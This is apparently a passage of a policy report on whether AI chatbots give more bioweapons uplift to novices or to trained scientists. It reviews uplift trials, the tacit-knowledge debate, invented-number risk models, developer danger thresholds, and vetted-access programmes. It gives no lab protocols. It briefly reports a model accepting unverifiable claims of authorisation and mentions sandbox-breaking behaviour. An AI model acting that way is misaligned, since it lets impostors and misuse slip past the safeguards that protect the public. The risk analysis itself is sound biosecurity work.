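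The laboratory trial allows a small check on both explanations, using general ability instead of training. Hong and colleagues found that among novices with only the internet, those who did better on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells (odds ratio 1.95, confidence interval 1.11 to 3.44). Among novices with AI, the odds ratio was 1.84 (0.94 to 3.62). If AI substitutes for ability, the ratio should be closer to 1 with AI, and if AI multiplies the advantage of ability, the ratio should be higher. The two ratios are similar, but the confidence intervals are so wide that either effect could be present.

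### Catching wrong advice

A third explanation is that people gain from AI if they can tell when it is wrong. Hong and colleagues think this may be why their novices gained so little, while other researchers have reported that AI systems speed up the work of trained scientists.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley similarly argues that in weapons programmes, someone without enough knowledge of the field can't evaluate a model's guidance, while an expert can interpret it better but still has to check it in the laboratory. An article from the University of Cambridge says that AI's usefulness depends partly on users' "absorptive capacity", roughly their ability to take in new knowledge and apply it.

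A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a project has ten steps, that the AI's advice on each step is right with probability $a$, and that the user catches and corrects wrong advice with probability $c$. The chance of getting one step right is

$$p = a + (1-a)c$$

Let the advice be right 80% of the time, and let a novice catch 10% of the errors and an expert 70%. Then the novice gets each step right 82% of the time and the expert 94%. That may not seem a large difference, but the chance of getting ten steps right in a row is

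$$0.82^{10} \approx 14\% \qquad 0.94^{10} \approx 54\%$$

The table repeats the calculation for other levels of accuracy.

| Advice that is right | Novice completes ten steps | Expert completes ten steps | Expert's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | under 1% | 20% | 19 points |
| 80% | 14% | 54% | 40 points |
| 90% | 39% | 74% | 35 points |
| 98% | 83% | 94% | 11 points |

With a poor model, novices and experts both usually fail. As the model improves, the experts' lead grows at first, because a few corrections are enough to make the project succeed. The lead peaks when the advice is right slightly more than 80% of the time, then shrinks because there are fewer errors for experts to catch.

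These figures are success rates with AI, and uplift also depends on how people would do without it. Suppose that unaided novices get each step right 70% of the time and unaided experts 90%, so 3% of novices and 35% of experts complete all ten steps. With advice that is right 80% of the time, novices gain 11 percentage points and experts 19. With advice that is right 98% of the time, novices gain 81 points and experts 59. Which group benefits more could depend on the model, even when the people and the task are the same.

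This could help explain why OpenAI's experts gained more in 2024 while less skilled people gained more in most of the later comparisons. But noise and flaws in the trials could explain the difference just as well. Meta's result also doesn't fit, because Llama 3 405B was a weak model and novices still seemed to gain more from it than experts.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation makes five assumptions, none of them quite true: the steps are independent, nobody retries a failed step, the work requires no manual skill, both groups get equally good advice, and neither group ever rejects correct advice.

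Rejecting good advice matters most when the model is very accurate. Suppose an expert wrongly overrules 5% of the correct advice and fails those steps, while a novice never overrules correct advice. If the advice is right 80% of the time, the expert completes the project 35% of the time and the novice 14%. If it is right 98% of the time, the expert succeeds only 57% of the time and the novice 83%. Checking everything can therefore help with a less accurate model and hurt with a more accurate one. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. The biologists who worked with Mythos Preview made slightly more critical mistakes than the model did alone.

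Retries help novices a great deal if each attempt is independent. When advice is right 80% of the time, allowing one retry per step raises the novice's chance of finishing from 14% to 72%, and the expert's from 54% to 96%. In practice, a retry helps only if the person sees that the step failed and does something different. In the laboratory trial, 27 of the novices with AI were still using the wrong pieces of DNA in their last attempt.

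Experts probably also get better advice because they ask better questions, which would increase their lead. No trial has counted how many wrong suggestions novices and experts each saw and caught, so the catch rates of 10% and 70% are guesses. The explanation is plausible, but the direct evidence for it is mostly comments from experts who tested the models.

### Evidence from ordinary work

Two field studies of ordinary jobs found opposite patterns. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed about 5,000 customer support agents while their company gradually introduced an AI tool that suggested replies. Agents with the tool solved about 14% more problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by about a third, while the most experienced gained very little.

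*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, some of whom could ask a GPT-4 mentor for advice over WhatsApp. On average, the mentor had no clear effect on business performance. Owners whose businesses were already doing well did about 15% better with it, but those who were struggling did about 8% worse.

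The accuracy of the advice could account for both results. Support agents deal with many similar problems, and the tool had learned from the company's past conversations, so a new agent could usually send its suggestion with few changes. Business advice is more open-ended. An owner has to choose which suggestions to follow and may not find out for months whether they were good. However, the struggling owners also asked about harder problems, so they may have received worse advice rather than been worse at judging it. The two studies also defined skill differently, one as success at answering customers and the other as success in running a business.

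Answering a virology question from a list of possible answers is more like handling a customer's query, and working in a laboratory for eight weeks is more like running a business. As we would expect from this comparison, novices gained a lot from AI on the virology questions and much less in the laboratory.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Good advice can't close the whole gap between novices and experts if the work also requires manual skill. Suppose novices manage the physical part of each step 90% of the time and experts 99%. Even with perfect advice, novices would complete a ten-step task only 35% of the time, compared with 90% for experts. How much AI can narrow the gap therefore depends partly on how much of the skill can't be put into words, and on how quickly people can learn it.

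Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that following instructions is harder than finding them. Biologists learn at the bench by failing repeatedly under someone more experienced, as plumbers and surgeons do. A student can need more than 50 attempts just to move small amounts of liquid accurately. Written instructions may call for doing this gently, but how gently depends on the material, the equipment and how long the sample has been standing. Someone working alone may also not realise what has gone wrong for weeks, if ever.

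Olvera's main historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. It released what it believed was a biological weapon and harmed nobody, because its members had misjudged several practical matters. The failure is good evidence that money and general scientific training are not enough. It is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge, since an experienced adviser could have explained at least some of those misjudgements in words.

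Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet factory that received detailed instructions and samples for a weapon designed by a Russian institute, and still needed five years to produce it. Scientists from the institute had to work alongside the factory's staff, and adapting the process to the new site took three years of experiments. Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that much of the necessary knowledge is spread across a team, and that no member has all of it. The factory's staff were professionals, so in this respect experts as well as novices may gain less from AI than written tests suggest. But making a weapon on an industrial scale is a much larger task than the laboratory work in the uplift trials, and the staff had neither the internet nor AI.

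Jia and colleagues at SecureBio take the opposite view. They argue that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, and that learning to run a whole procedure correctly and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. They think learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a barrier for novices, but say that the simplest routes to harm don't require it.

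They point out that American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that some 7,500 students a year, including high-schoolers, take part in iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems. Basic laboratory skills are common, judging by these numbers, but most of those students had teachers, whom Olvera considers essential. The numbers are therefore not evidence that people can easily acquire the skills alone.

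The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is better evidence on this point because the participants had no instructor. At first so few could measure liquids accurately that on the second day the researchers relaxed the standard for moving on. By the end, about four in five had met the original standard, with or without AI. More than half of those without AI had also grown cells over several generations. Olvera seems to be right that these skills are difficult at first, and Jia and colleagues seem to be right that many people can learn them within weeks. Far fewer participants succeeded at the harder tasks.

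The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest, since both think expert judgement takes years to develop. They disagree about how long it takes to learn the basic skills, and trials can measure that. They also disagree about whether a harmful project requires expert judgement. Jia and colleagues claim that the simplest routes don't. This is the most important part of their argument and the hardest for outsiders to check, because the details would be dangerous to publish.

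### Turning skill into instructions

Tacit knowledge may also be easier to write down than scientists think. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, Donoughe, who was stepping down as director of SecureBio's AI group, says that when SecureBio studied the question, scientists tended to overestimate both their own abilities and the difficulty of putting their knowledge into a usable form. Donoughe gives no figures and says it is an open question how much expertise is impossible to write down.

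Brent and McKelvey of RAND go further in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), proposing to break tacit knowledge into separate abilities and suggesting that a model might be able to give guidance in words for each one. Their main example is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian terrorist with no real scientific training who taught himself difficult chemistry from the internet and built a bomb. They think his work was more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses. His success shows that an untrained person can learn such work alone, but not how often people who try it succeed. Skill in chemistry also may not carry over to living material, because a contaminated culture can get steadily worse while a chemical impurity usually stays the same.

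People began recording laboratory skill long before chatbots. Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology has partly eroded some kinds of tacit knowledge. Zimmer (2026), in the *New York Times*, describes a journal that has published videos of experiments since 2006, a website where scientists have shared and discussed their procedures since 2014, and a new company, Transfyr, that collects video, sound and sensor data from working laboratories. Such recordings might eventually let AI systems comment on what someone is doing at the bench. Olvera expects automation to replace some of this skill, but notes that experts currently have to calibrate automated equipment for each new task, so a novice can't simply take over the equipment.

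If novices can learn basic skills and tacit knowledge more easily than critics assume, more of them could do the work, but the uplift from AI might still be small. Breivik had no AI model, and both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

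## What the results imply about who could do harm

The trials don't show whether AI adds more danger by helping untrained people or trained ones. They measure how much a model helps participants do a task, but the danger also depends on how many people want to cause harm, how likely they were to succeed without AI, and how much damage they would do. AI developers already set separate danger levels for helping people with basic training and helping experts, and they give some vetted users access with fewer restrictions. But nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of how much AI helps experts in a wet lab, so there is little evidence of how much it helps the scientists who get this access.

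### Possible attackers and the people in the trials

| Possible attacker | Closest people in the trials | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained individual | The non-scientists who answered biology questions for Zhang and colleagues; the Los Alamos volunteers | Researchers supplied ready-made questions, or materials and a laboratory |
| Science graduate | The novices who wrote acquisition plans for Anthropic; the mostly undergraduate participants in the eight-week laboratory trial | The plans stayed on paper; the laboratory work stopped after eight weeks |
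| Small group with one trained member | The five teams of three that planned harmful scenarios with Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, each with a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled AI user | No control group and no laboratory work |
| Well-resourced team | The specialist teams in the crop-defence exercises | 16 hours, no laboratory and a defensive problem |

Trial participants least resemble the two kinds of group, because most of them worked alone. In a small group, the trained member could check the model's advice and show the others how to do things by hand, while the others did the slow, repetitive work. AI might help such a group more than it would help any member alone, or less if the trained member already knew most of the information the model could provide. Trials of individuals can't show which is true.

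The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes University of Cambridge research which found that Boko Haram militants had used several companies' AI models, including to design weapons. This shows that the militants were interested in the technology, but not how much the models helped, because there was no comparison with work done without them.

Participants also differ from attackers in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Researchers choose reliable people and pay them to work until the study ends. An attacker may be less capable than a bright undergraduate but willing to keep trying for years. Secrecy makes an attacker's work harder, since it is risky to ask a colleague for advice or order supplies openly. An attacker may also get less help from AI, because researchers often gave participants models without the usual safeguards, whereas an attacker using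 a commercial service could be blocked or noticed.

Trials leave out much of what an attack requires besides laboratory work. Let $L$ be the chance of succeeding in the laboratory, and $R$ the chance that everything else goes right, from getting materials to avoiding detection. The chance of a successful attack is then

$$P = L \times R$$

Suppose AI raises $L$ from 10% to 20% and $R$ is 5% with or without it. A laboratory trial would show a gain of 10 percentage points, but the attacker's overall chance would rise by only half a point, from 0.5% to 1%. The ratio is 2 in both cases. The ratio from a laboratory trial may therefore be a better guide to real attacks than the difference, if AI helps only with the laboratory work.

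That condition may not hold. If AI also doubled $R$, the overall chance would quadruple. Jasper Götting of SecureBio says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that the operational side of weapons development is less well understood than the laboratory side. The experts who tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic thought it was very strong at logistics and other high-level planning, so a laboratory trial could miss an important part of how the model helps.

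According to Hindustan Times, no publicly disclosed experiment has shown whether AI helps people make real pathogens rather than harmless substitutes. No study has tested whether it helps them sustain production long enough to make a weapon at scale.

### How developers divide users by skill

Anthropic's policy for managing catastrophic risks has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential and use them. CB-2, the threshold behind the crop-defence exercises, concerns replacing the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon.

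OpenAI draws a similar line in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to classify dangerous capabilities. A model is rated High in biology if it gives meaningful help to novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) who want to create a known threat. It is rated Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process through connected laboratory equipment without a person.

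The "novices" in these policies thus have more training than the English and film graduates in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The participants in the eight-week laboratory trial are a closer match.

In September 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 and judged that it had not reached CB-2. The summary of its system card states without qualification that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but the detailed section says that it is difficult to be fully confident and that Anthropic is assuming so as a precaution. Anthropic considers the risk of catastrophe in this category low but not negligible with its safeguards in place.

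Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes some of the evidence from the system card. Teams again had 16 hours, and one of the problems concerned viruses that infect bacteria. A team of specialists in these viruses wrote the best report, but no report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. Their equivalent estimate for work done with Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Most participants said they could not have finished in time without AI. Anthropic also found that the model often exaggerated how new an idea was and misjudged which technical details mattered.

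thezvi agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic doesn't say what result would have led to a different one. That is a fair complaint. A low feasibility score is a good reason to think the model can't yet replace a leading specialist, but without a stated limit, outsiders can't tell how close it is. Anthropic also changed the definition during the year, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

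OpenAI first treated a product as High in biology in July 2025, also as a precaution. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards that year because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

Neither company's thresholds clearly cover a trained scientist who uses AI to make a known weapon. CB-1 and High apply to helping people with basic training, while CB-2 and Critical apply to new weapons, so a model that helped only trained scientists make known weapons could stay below all four levels. In 2024 OpenAI rated o1-preview medium risk for roughly this kind of help, reasoning that such experts already know a great deal. Whether that assumption is safe is part of a wider disagreement about whether uplift to novices or experts matters more.

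### Trained people first, or untrained people in greater numbers

The argument for focusing on trained people is that they need less help. A biologist stuck on one step may need only one good answer, whereas a beginner needs hundreds and must act on all of them. Trained people can also ask better questions and reject more bad answers, so they should be able to use a new model's abilities before beginners can. If so, a company that waits for a trial to show uplift among novices will be warned only after trained people have benefited for some time. Cassidy Nelson, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, also thinks that people with an advanced degree in biology may be more likely to gain from AI, according to Hindustan Times.

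Past attacks partly support this view. The FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States, to a government biodefence scientist. But training doesn't guarantee success. Aum Shinrikyo had educated members and plenty of money, yet it failed with biological weapons.

The trials offer less support for the idea that experts gain first. In most of the hacking trials, less skilled people appeared to gain more, and in Meta's trial, Llama 3 405B gave security professionals no measurable help. Even if experts do gain first, novices may soon catch up. Less than two years after Meta's trial, an AI agent could complete similar attacks almost unaided. Gains among experts are a useful early warning only if companies have time to act before novices catch up.

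Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, instead emphasises how many people could do harm. In an essay that Transformer quotes, he writes that powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious people of average ability, and that there are "potentially a large number of such people out there". He expects that if killing millions became easy, one of them would eventually do it. He also expects AI to let people who already have expertise cause even more destruction.

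Transformer reports that the United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences a year. Over a 30-year career, that adds up to roughly 300,000 people, or about one in 1,100 of the population. If people with and without these doctorates were equally likely to want to commit such an attack, untrained attackers would outnumber those with doctorates by about 1,100 to one. For AI to add as much risk through trained attackers as through untrained ones, it would have to raise each trained attacker's chance of success by about 1,100 times as many percentage points.

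That assumption is doubtful. Many violent people never consider biology, perhaps because they know nothing about it and a gun is easier to use. Many people without a doctorate also have useful laboratory training. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University says in the same article that having the skills doesn't mean wanting to use a biological weapon, and David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, says that most people don't want to commit terrorism. These observations help explain why so few trained people have attacked, and they suggest that the number of determined untrained attackers may be small.

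### An example with invented numbers

Let $n$ be the number of people who attempt an attack, $p_0$ each person's chance of success without AI, and $p_1$ the chance with it. The expected number of extra successes is

$$n \times (p_1 - p_0)$$

| | Untrained attackers | Trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 100 | 2 |
| Chance of success without AI | 0.01% | 1% |
| Chance of success with AI | 0.05% | 3% |
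| Ratio | 5 | 3 |
| Gain in percentage points | 0.04 | 2 |
| Expected extra successes | 0.04 | 0.04 |

AI adds 0.04 expected successes in each group, or one for every 25 such groups. It multiplies the untrained attackers' chance of success by a larger factor, but it raises the trained attackers' chance by 50 times as many percentage points. Because there are 50 times as many untrained attackers, AI adds the same risk in both groups.

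The tie between the two groups depends on the assumptions. With 1,000 untrained attackers instead of 100, untrained attackers would account for about 91% of the extra successes. With the original 100, trained attackers would account for about 91% of the extra harm if their successful attacks did ten times as much damage on average. No trial measures how many untrained attackers there are or how much more damage trained attackers do.

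AI could also change how many people try. If a helpful chatbot made an attack seem possible and another 100 untrained people tried it as a result, 200 people would each have a 0.05% chance of success. The expected number of successes would rise from 0.01 to 0.1, an increase of 0.09 instead of the 0.04 expected without the extra people. A trial can't detect this effect, because the researchers decide who attempts the task.

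Even the chances of success are far too small to measure directly. Researchers would need about 30,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise assumed for untrained attackers, from 0.01% to 0.05%. They would need about 760 per group for the trained attackers' rise from 1% to 3%. The laboratory trial had about 76 people per group and could not rule out a gain of 6.9 percentage points, over 170 times the gain assumed for untrained attackers.

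Trials can still help narrow the ratio. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied novices' success on a typical laboratory task by about 1.4. If the same factor applied to the whole attack, AI would raise the untrained attackers' chance from 0.01% to 0.014% and add only 0.004 expected successes, a tenth as many as in the table. But that estimate comes from models released by mid-2025 and leaves out any help with planning and logistics. The trials don't provide a comparable factor for trained people.

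Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, considers the net effect of chatbots on current biological risk relatively limited, according to a summary of a New York Times analysis on the Greek news site enikos.gr. He expects that to change as companies develop models specifically for biological research. Those models would probably help people with training first, because using them and interpreting the results requires some knowledge of biology.

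### The missing trial of experts in a laboratory

A mid-2026 review found no controlled trial of AI help for experts in a wet lab, and none appears to have come out by mid-November. Joe Torres, a senior author on the eight-week trial, told Hindustan Times that the field still lacks good data on whether AI has the most effect when used by experienced laboratory scientists or by "AI power users", who are very good at getting results from models. His group has scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026.

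Experts are difficult to study partly because they vary so much. A biologist three years out of a doctorate and the head of a laboratory with 20 years in virology both count as experts, but they would perform very differently without AI. Researchers could recruit more experts to even out the differences, but experts are scarce, busy and expensive.

A crossover trial, in which each expert does one task with AI and another without it, would reduce this problem. Basque and colleagues used a similar design for reverse engineering. Let $r$ be the correlation between a person's scores on the two tasks. Compared with a trial that has separate groups, a crossover trial needs only this fraction of the participants:

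$$\frac{1 - r}{2}$$

With a correlation of 0.7, 15 experts would give as precise a result as 100 experts split into separate groups. Such a trial would be harder to run in a laboratory, where each task can take weeks.

Choosing a task is also difficult. Experts could do so well on a routine procedure without AI that they have little room to improve, although researchers could still measure whether AI makes them faster. METR has pointed out that success is hard to define on a task that is new even to experts.

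Making the task realistic would also be dangerous. Making parts of a biological weapon to show that AI helps would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, according to Hindustan Times. A Microsoft team designed altered genetic sequences on a computer but did not make any of them, having heard that this might look like weapons development. If a trial with experts produced a better method for something harmful, the researchers would have created the knowledge they were worried about.

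These are good reasons not to test experts on real weapons, but they don't rule out a trial with difficult, harmless work. Governments may be better placed than companies to run trials that are more sensitive. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. A trial of this kind would fit well with the lab's work, since part of its purpose is to make sure AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon.

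### Vetted access for scientists

Companies can't wait for such a trial before deciding who may use their models for biology. The same information can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon, so a filter that blocks dangerous requests also blocks useful research. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have therefore set up trusted access programmes, which vet users before giving them more advanced capabilities.

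Anthropic does this by releasing the same model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program to use Mythos, which has fewer of these safeguards. When Fable blocks a biology request, an older model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

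In the invented example, blocking the 100 untrained attackers would halve the added risk, from 0.08 expected successes to 0.04, even if both trained attackers passed vetting. If vetting stopped one of them, the added risk would fall to 0.02. The policy would achieve much less if trained attackers accounted for most of the risk, because it would give the strongest model to the people most able to misuse it.

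The most serious objection to vetting is that a credential is evidence of skill but only weak evidence of intent. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Enikos.gr reported that some of the suspicious requests appeared to come from state laboratories. A scientist at such a laboratory might have excellent qualifications and a respectable employer. Vetting ties an account to a known person or organisation, which may deter some misuse and makes misuse easier to investigate, but a company also needs to monitor what approved users do.

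The check also has to happen outside the conversation. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. If a model accepted a user's unverified claim to be a scientist, an impostor would get much of the benefit of a real credential.

Exemptions can also cover more use than they seem to. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic ran without its biological weapons filters for 133 million exchanges with contractors over about 11 months. That number doesn't show that any contractor misused a model. But the contractors were exempt because of their role, which, like a degree, is an imperfect guide to what someone will do.

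Other objections concern scientists who don't get access. A student, or a researcher in a country whose institutions the company doesn't know, may find it harder to qualify than someone at a famous university. Strict filters can also block a lot of harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring fields such as virology and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust, according to Help Net Security. If that is right, many of the earlier blocks did not improve safety. More accurate filters would help ordinary users without anyone having to judge their qualifications.

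Vetting also does nothing about models that anyone can download or that a government develops itself. According to a policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state programme mostly has to be deterred. Hindustan Times reports that RAND similarly recommends combining access limits with materials screening, misuse detection and deterrence. Controls on materials work against both novices and experts, whichever group gains more from AI.
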